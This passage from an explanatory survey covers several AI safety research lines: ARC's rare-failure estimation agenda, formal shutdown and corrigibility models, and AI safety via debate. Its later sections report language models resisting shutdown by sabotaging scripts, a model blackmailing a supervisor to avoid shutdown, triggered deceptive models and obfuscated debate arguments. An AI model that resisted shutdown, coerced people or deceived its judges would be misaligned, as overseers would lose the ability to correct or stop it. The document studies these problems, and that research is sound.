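Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU gives its output a mean of zero. Uncorrelated inputs then stay uncorrelated, and a pair with a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two. For networks that use this shifted ReLU, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new rare property: no input in a given set makes every output negative.

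The conjecture is much more precise than the question about the vault, but it concerns untrained circuits and a property nobody cares about for its own sake. Even a proof would show only that explanations exist, and people would still have to find them.

### Events too rare to sample

ARC also wanted to use heuristic arguments to estimate the probability of rare failures. The usual way to estimate a probability is to run the model many times and count how often the event occurs. If the event has probability *p*, the relative error after *N* runs is about 1/√(*pN*), so estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. With far fewer than 1/*p* runs, the count will almost certainly be zero, just as it would be if the event were impossible.

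Failures this rare matter because circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that constantly checks whether the year is 2032, behaves perfectly if it isn't, and does something completely different if it is. Testers could try to fool it with fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model may detect inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomising the details testers can't get right, such as the president's name, so that some tiny fraction of the fakes is convincing. Nobody would have to find a convincing fake, because a good estimator would use the model's internals to assign the dangerous behaviour a non-zero probability, and developers could train against that estimate.

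Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested this on transformer language models with one to four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model picking a particular unlikely token as its top choice for the next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Their best method using the model's internals splits its final activity into two parts and recombines the parts from different runs, so that a thousand runs yield a million combinations. It beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which tries inputs more likely to trigger the event and then corrects for having favoured them.

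On small trained models, examining the model's internals wasn't yet the best approach. Hilton still expects methods that search for triggering inputs to fail in the worst case, since cryptographers can build functions whose triggers nobody can find by searching. His team went back to simpler networks and to theory.

Rare-failure estimation has a numerical answer that ARC could get right or wrong, which the vault problem never had. But it assumes that somebody has already defined the catastrophe, and the reporter problem was difficult because people can't always recognise one.

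### Matching random sampling

By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had settled on random sampling as the standard to beat. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case where knowing a model's structure greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability 10^−18, so it would take about 10^18 runs to see it once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

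ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, there is an estimation procedure that takes a particular network of that kind, an explanation of its structure and a target accuracy. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters. The procedure must be at least as accurate as sampling while using no more computation, up to a constant factor. It must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it derives its estimates from how the network works, without relying on the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

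A mechanistic procedure can't extrapolate from samples. Suppose a network takes *n* bits, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and the procedure checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic procedure has to estimate 100/2^*n*, because it has no reason to change its estimate of 0 for the inputs it hasn't checked. If the output is always 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, but the procedure needs that explanation before it can estimate 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though its researchers say they usually agree on particular cases.

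The first version of the principle was flawed because the "explanation" could simply state the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. Another version requires that a program monitoring the training be able to produce the explanation in about the time the training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

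ARC could now test its methods against a baseline that anyone can run. But it set aside the case in which a clever model fools the catastrophe detector, because it has a separate plan for that. If the detector relies on the vault's cameras and the photograph fools it, the alarm doesn't go off, so even a perfect estimate of how often the alarm goes off won't include the theft.

### What a wide random network does on average

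The first large success concerned random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) over Gaussian inputs, given its randomly drawn weights. In an MLP, every neuron receives a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs.

We can calculate a single ReLU neuron's average output without sampling when its input is Gaussian. If the input has mean 0 and variance 1, the average is the integral of *z* e^(−*z*²/2)/√(2π) over positive *z*, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it to within 0.001 by sampling would take about 340,000 draws. For an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*.

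The simplest version of the method applies this formula layer by layer:

1. Start with the known mean and variance of the inputs.
2. Use the weights to compute the mean and approximate variance of each neuron's input.
3. Pretend that this input is exactly Gaussian, and use the formula to get the neuron's average output. A similar formula gives its average square, and so its variance.
4. Repeat for the next layer.

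Treating a neuron's input as Gaussian when it isn't causes errors. Suppose a neuron adds up two ReLU outputs, each from its own standard Gaussian input. The sum has mean 0.80 and is never negative, so applying ReLU leaves the mean at 0.80. The formula gives 0.87 because a Gaussian would sometimes be negative. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms with random signs, so the sum is much closer to Gaussian and the error shrinks.

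Wu and colleagues reduce it further by tracking *cumulants*, quantities that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from the Gaussian shape. If the method tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network of width *n*, its mean squared error shrinks like 1/*n*^*K*. Without two adjustments, mainly to how the method handles a neuron's relation to itself, the error doesn't shrink with width at all.

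They prove that for a fixed number of layers and a demanding enough accuracy target, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor of about the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to others. Their experiments use ReLU, with these results at width 256:

| Hidden layers | Compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | error about 1,000 times smaller |
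| 4 | error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The method gets less accurate with depth because errors build up from layer to layer, whereas sampling gets no worse. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in running time the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code yet.

The rare-event test is closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a switch that turns on only when its input exceeds 3, then estimated how often the switch turns on. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method kept its relative error under 30% down to probabilities of about one in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than sampling could handle with the same computation. The estimates can be differentiated, so developers can also train on them.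 In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate another this way, slightly less efficiently than by ordinary training.

This is an advance on the 2025 experiments, where methods using internals lost. However, a random network has not been trained, so it has no 2032 check and no plan to rob a vault. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, and the inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder. In a trained network, the high-order cumulants that the method discards may be the ones that matter.

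### Three trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Very small networks show how much harder it is. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the longest studying a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries, and ARC can explain why. The difference between the network's two output scores is *a* times the first number minus *b* times the second, with different values of *a* and *b* in each of six regions. The answer is right in four regions whatever those values are, but in the other two it is reliable only if *a* and *b* are almost equal. Training has made them equal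 to within about one part in 2,000, and the error rate follows from the remaining mismatch. Measuring that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also counts, in bits, how much luck an explanation leaves unaccounted for, which it calls surprise accounting. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters adds 14 bits, comparing *a* with *b* in four regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about how much selection training applied, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

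The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries, and thinks it more or less understands the network.

ARC's researchers have not yet fully explained the third network, which has 432 parameters and takes ten numbers as input, with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what some of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number up to the step before last, and several others compute the largest number with one entry left out. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons have dense connections that they couldn't untangle, and they couldn't use what they knew to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC says that doing so for most of the larger models in the collection would be a major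 research breakthrough.

A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger. ARC studied these networks mostly by hand and eventually wants an algorithm to do this, so the difference in size alone doesn't show that the approach will fail on large models. Still, AlgZoo is the best available evidence on how far the theory has to go, and it suggests the difficulty begins as soon as a network has learned something moderately complicated.

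### The dispute over the agenda

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that the plan could work. One of his objections is that some facts a model learns have no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". A method for finding explanations therefore has to take some facts as given. But it might then also take "this model behaves nicely when asked to" as given, and so miss the deception it was supposed to uncover.

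Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its mind about this. ARC used to think it might have to take as given even facts such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take as given only facts about outside data, preferring the simplest. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano acknowledges that this change makes the agenda more ambitious and shifts the difficulty to its earlier steps. The 432-parameter network is a purely computational system, so ARC can no longer attribute its failure on that network to brute facts about the world.

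Matolcsi also doubts anomaly detection. A model that behaves well only until it can safely stop may have the same reason for doing so throughout training, so no change in its reasons would raise an alarm. An honest model in a new situation may also behave well for unusual reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no real answer yet. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture and that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. The idea is mostly on hold, and he lists it as an optional part of the plan.

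His plan is to watch a model's training, record structure as it forms, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. He wants to watch training because of a counterexample of the sort ARC has always used. Most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does when run. If a network's weights could be scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

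Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether a short digest of the training process would be enough to answer questions that can't be answered from the finished weights. Aaronson offered a possible counterexample based on the RSA encryption system. In it, the training data is a very long number *x*, and the "trained model" is *b*^*x* modulo *N*, where *N* is a product of two large primes. A short digest of *x* exists that would also give *c*^*x* modulo *N* for any other suitable *c*, but nobody knows how to compute it without factoring *N*. Real training may be nothing like this, but ARC can't assume that when it looks for the worst case.

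Rare-failure estimation has a similar problem. A scheming model could fail only when its input contains a trigger that nobody can produce today, such as the factors of a famous large number, which would make the estimated probability of failure too low to detect. Hilton points out that testers may be able to specify inputs they can't write down, for example as "all inputs that a certain function turns into a long string of zeros". That would help only if they thought of the right kind of trigger.

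In 2026 a mathematician who had considered working on the agenda, and whom ARC had turned down for a training programme, raised another objection. Winer allows ordinary sampling of the data that a model receives, arguing that training has optimised the model, possibly to fool people, but nothing has optimised nature. The critic points out that AI systems now generate much of the data that other AI systems receive. He accepts that sampling such data still works, but doubts that it still reveals what people want. He also praises the mathematics of the random-network result, but notes that a faster way of training networks advances capabilities as well as safety.

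Winer says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to. On identifying structure, he says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to run the organisation despite all this. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People would then need a different approach and might have only months or years to find it in the middle of a crisis, so he wants some of the thinking done beforehand.

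He describes ARC's approach as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely and which mathematicians and physicists generally assume. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a process like the one that trains a network could also find an explanation of the network. He gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and expects its work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

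His critics could accept those numbers and still choose to work on something else. The larger disagreement is over the second bet, and there is little evidence on it, because ARC's clear successes are with random networks and it understands trained networks only up to a size somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters. Christiano thinks that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

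## Recording what the formal problem keeps and leaves out

Researchers who simplify a problem can easily forget which difficulties they removed. To guard against this, they can write down the features of the danger before they start proving things, and mark each as kept, altered or dropped. For each altered or dropped feature, they also ask whether restoring it could reverse the result. Usually it couldn't, but an omission that matters is easy to miss in a long list of harmless ones.

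The shutdown problem is a good case to practise on, because researchers have spent more than ten years finding out what its first formal version left out. The danger is that people build a capable AI, discover that its goal is slightly wrong, and find that it won't let them switch it off. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent out for coffee, which has a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

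### The three-step model

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced this danger to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the normal task, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

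1. shuts down when they press the button;
2. doesn't try to stop them pressing it;
3. doesn't press it itself or get them to press it;
4. builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise does the task as well as it can.

Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 1. There is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button, and blocking it reduces the agent's payoff by 2. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If it blocks the button, its payoff is 10 − 2 = 8, so it blocks the button.

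The programmers could raise the reward for shutting down to anything between 6 and 10 in this example. Above 10, the agent would want them to press the button and might misbehave to make them do it. But the less reward the agent loses by blocking the button, the closer the shutdown reward has to be to exactly 10, and the right figure changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way round this. He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he proposed making it indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the agent gets a correction whenever the programmers press the button. The correction equals what it would have expected from the task minus what it expects from shutting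 down, which here is 10 − 1 = 9. The agent now expects 10 whether or not the programmers press the button. Blocking the button is worth only 8, so the agent leaves it alone.

Suppose the agent is running a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower its utility by 0.1. The corrected agent gets 9.9 if it does this and 10 if it doesn't, so it doesn't. A harsher penalty doesn't help. If shutting down while the machines keep running counts as −1,000, the correction rises to 1,010 and the total is still 10. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any utility, however little, to keep its shutdown working.

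The corrected agent also chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to arrange for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button.

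Soares and colleagues left the problem open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has since proved that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward function can meet all five requirements. It proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with safety ahead of the task.

### Where the numbers come from

One way to find out what a model omits is to take a worked example and ask what would determine each number in real life.

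Soares and colleagues admit that it's hard to say what shutting down means for a capable agent. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, shutting down could mean stopping all the machinery at once, perhaps endangering people nearby, or spending days taking apart what it has built. The model replaces this question with an action labelled "shutdown", which has a value of 1. This simplification makes the toy problem easier than the real one, so it can't explain why the indifference correction fails.

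Blocking lowers the agent's utility by 2. The agent would block for any loss below 4.5, and a more capable agent can presumably block with a smaller loss, so the exact figure doesn't matter much.

The 50% chance of a press is more suspicious, because the model represents the press as a chance event. People press a shutdown button because they have noticed something wrong, and an agent could learn from that. The 10 is also suspicious, because the model leaves out training and instructions, so the task is worth 10 whatever anyone tells the agent.

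Soares and colleagues considered agents that are unsure of their goal and learn from people, but they didn't expect this to help much. They give the example of an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

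### A robot that learns from the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the human's reason for pressing the off switch back into the formal problem. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It is considering an action, and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

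Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is the best option, so the robot leaves its off switch alone without any correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never has a reason to disable the switch if the human is perfectly rational.

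If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 40%, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err by acting at once. A robot that is 99% sure its action is right stops deferring once the human errs more than 1% of the time. People would sometimes want this. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

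If the robot instead treats the human's choice as a random event, waiting never beats the better of its other two options. The 50% in the earlier example was based on this assumption. So this omission could reverse the result.

The game also limits the robot to one decision, with the human's choice as its only evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of evidence might disable the switch, learn what it could, and only then decide. Even a rational human can choose badly if the robot knows something she doesn't, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies how such private information affects the incentive to avoid shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, only an uncertain robot will leave the switch alone. But if designers make the robot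 as uncertain as possible, it won't know which actions are worth proposing.

### A mistake in the robot's uncertainty

The robot's uncertainty could be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. A robot with this error thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

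This robot is uncertain, but the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers. It takes the risky action whatever the human says, because even 2 is more than 1. It also ignores a shutdown instruction, because it values shutting down at 0. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Her payoff is never more than 2 in any game, so she loses on average whatever she does. The theorem about rational humans doesn't apply, because it assumes that the robot reasons from a correct model of what the human might want.

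Programmers could hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else, for an average of 0.9. But the robot will bypass the button if it can reach its goal another way. A simple indifference correction prevents this only if the detour leaves the robot worse off. If the robot gains even slightly, perhaps by reusing the button's parts, it takes the detour.

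Carey argues that people need a shutdown button for cases where everything else has failed. The 2015 model includes the programmers' mistake but not the reason for pressing the button. The off-switch game adds that reason but assumes there is no mistake. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* says that "where there's a proof there's also an assumption", but adds that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly.

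### Thornley's conditions

The 2015 model also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, shows that much weaker assumptions lead to similar trouble. He proves three theorems, which say roughly the following:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. This needs six conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead and not minding, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.
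- A useful agent will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of a given length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most 6, so it cares which it gets in at least 30.
- A patient agent will pay to get its way. If it sometimes accepts less now for more later, it will in some cases give something up now to control the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will pay.

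An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of the conditions, so Thornley asks of each whether people could train a useful agent to break it. An agent that never thought a step ahead would be useless. Tampering is a complicated concept, so nobody could be sure that an agent trained to dislike it had learned the concept well enough. He thinks Completeness is the condition worth exploring. It requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Without it, the agent could have no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, and still have none if the long life contained four.

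Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested this by training agents to collect coins on small grids, with a button that makes the game last longer. The agents got nearly perfect scores for neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every game length equally likely. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a fraction of the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

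Thorstad objects that this makes agents much worse at their work. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that picks a length at random and then collects every coin scores perfectly on both measures, but averages about 50 coins instead of the possible 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem has much bearing on catastrophes. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to. In the theorem, nobody has told the agent anything. A request to shut down would warn it that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that cared at all about human preferences would have a reason to comply. The off-switch game restored this source of information. Thorstad sees a large gap between an agent that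 isn't perfectly aligned and one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and he thinks people who expect the second need to argue for it. That seems fair, though the obvious reply is Carey's faulty robot, which shows that a single sign error can be enough to produce such an agent.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two repairs. It models shutdown as a game in which the AI is unsure what people want and is allowed to leave some options unranked.

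### Language models with unfinished tasks

In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether real language models resist being shut down. In the experiment described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a model works through a series of maths problems and partway through receives a warning that asking for the next problem will shut down its machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on. The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

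On the face of it, this is what the 2015 model predicts. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looked into the cause, using a similar set-up and 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version of the instructions:

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
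| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs, because the team counted any other action as a failure, including an attempt by the model to save its work. A true failure rate of up to about 0.3% could still produce no failures in 1,000 runs. Even so, the wording had a very large effect. In another version, the shutdown instruction came only after the model had submitted its answers, and the model complied every time.

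Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. But the 2015 model doesn't contain a survival drive either. Its agent blocks the button because finishing the task is worth 10. Once the task is done, staying on gains it nothing and blocking still reduces its payoff by 2, so it would let people shut it down, just as Gemini did. The test with the finished task is therefore evidence against a survival drive, but not against the 2015 model. The effect of the clearer instructions is harder to explain with the model, because instructions can't change the value its agent places on the task.

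A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the language models were following the logic people had worried about, but gave explicit instructions more weight. In reply, one of the investigators distinguished a narrow version of that logic ("shutdown would stop me finishing this task") from a general tendency toward self-preservation that training might produce. He thought the narrow version and instruction-following were enough to explain everything they saw. The commenter didn't accept the distinction, since a system that reasons this way about one task only has to notice that the same reasoning applies to others. The experiment can't settle this, because the task came from the prompt and a better prompt could override it. Settling it would require testing a system with a goal that instructions can't override.

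### Other causes of resistance

Newer models still occasionally resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding work and gave the models a tool for checking that a request came from the real operator. In 63,000 tests on seven models, overall failure rates on the three sets of tasks were 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6%. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never failed more than 0.3% of the time.

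In the recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, and the most common reason it gave was that the task came first. That fits the 2015 formal model, as far as models' stated reasons can be trusted. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious.

In the 2015 model, only the programmers can press the button, so the agent has no reason to doubt a shutdown request. Without that assumption, any stranger can switch off an agent that obeys every shutdown message. In a smaller test without the checking tool, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeys real requests, stopped for 26.

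Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which language models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The agent in the 2015 formal model would protect another machine only if doing so helped with its task.

These experiments also leave out goals picked up in training. Biyani and colleagues supplied every goal in the prompt, and they point out that a trained goal might produce more resistance. They also tested only whether a model obeys a shutdown request once it arrives. A model that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score, although the 2015 model is mostly about preventing the button press. An Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes comes closer to testing prevention. Claude 4 read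 fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

An unfinished task, the assumed cause of resistance in the 2015 model, also seems to cause much of the resistance in language models. But in these tests the task's influence on them isn't fixed the way it is for the agent in the 2015 model, and some of the resistance has other causes. The table records this for the 2015 model, though most of its last column would have been guesswork in 2015.

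| Feature of the danger | In the 2015 model | Could restoring it stop the resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interferes with the goal | Kept | – |
| The programmers may have got the goal wrong | Kept | – |
| People have a reason for pressing the button | Dropped | Yes, if the agent's idea of what they want is roughly right |
| Instructions can change the goal | Dropped | Yes, for goals from a prompt; unknown for goals from training |
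| Someone else may send the shutdown request | Dropped | No, it gives the agent another reason to resist |
| Shutting down is hard to define | Altered to one labelled action | No, it makes the problem harder |
| The agent may be unable to rank some outcomes | Altered so that it ranks all of them | Possibly, but the agent may do less useful work |

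## Testing the assumptions that make the theorem provable

A theorem's proof depends on certain assumptions, usually only a few, so a reader can test each one without relying on someone to have remembered and listed every omission. The test is to ask whether anyone would still be worried if the assumption were true of real AI. If nobody would, the danger is that the assumption is false, and the theorem doesn't reduce that danger. The off-switch theorem, for example, assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might want, and few people fear a robot like that.

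AI safety via debate is a good example for this test because researchers knew which assumption the proof needed, saw it fail with real people, and have since tried several replacements.

### A weak judge and two perfect debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people can't check. Two systems, Alice and Bob, play a zero-sum game in which they take short turns arguing about a question, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents choose to pursue, not every argument about Alaska and Bali. The proposal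 depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

To find out how much a weak judge could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. The theorem is that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that gets the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

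The proof is short. If Alice can offer one piece of evidence, the judge can settle any question whose right answer has evidence that is quick to check. If Bob can then reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a move that survives every reply. Each further turn extends this pattern, and by a textbook result, a polynomial number of turns is enough to settle any question in PSPACE.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^200, a number with 61 digits. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 200 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

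Optimal play here requires Bob to know which half is wrong, and he can't know that without counting the primes himself. That would take about 10^30 steps with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. If he guesses, and Alice always confines her error to one half, he has a 1 in 2^200 chance of following the error through every split.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI by having people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. At first the dishonest side could win by being evasive or ambiguous, so her team changed the rules. Under one new rule, a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of an ambiguous statement, which makes it hard for the opponent to change the statement's meaning later.

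Then the team found a tactic it couldn't stop, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. They argue from this claim, then do the same with more claims like it. Before long the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but even the person who built it doesn't know where.

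Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound 1,000-step argument, and the two cases will look almost the same to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if it is short or robust enough that random checks would expose its flaws. For example, if a 1,000-step argument's conclusion could be false only when at least 100 steps were wrong, 44 random checks would expose a false conclusion 99% of the time. They think many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough.

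The 2018 theorem therefore fails the test. Debate is meant for cases where an AI misleads people about something they can't check, but the proof assumes an opponent who can check anything. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might require too much computation. The experiments later showed that ordinary people could create this situation on purpose, in plain English, for every physics question the team studied. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano expect that the judge can trust only conclusions with a proof short enough to write out and check, a much smaller class than PSPACE.

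### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with no limits, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is.

Roughly, Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps a person could judge. Bob reads it and names a wrong step, and a person checks that step. The 1,000-step argument is no longer a problem, since Bob can go through every step.

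The new assumption is that Alice can write the argument out. An AI may reach its answer through short reasoning that only it understands, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that a version for human readers can be far too long for the AI to produce. This assumption is safer than the old one because when it fails, there is no debate to mislead anyone. But it loses the main attraction of the 2018 game, which was that the judge could trust a huge argument after following a single path through it.

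### Estimating where the flaw might be

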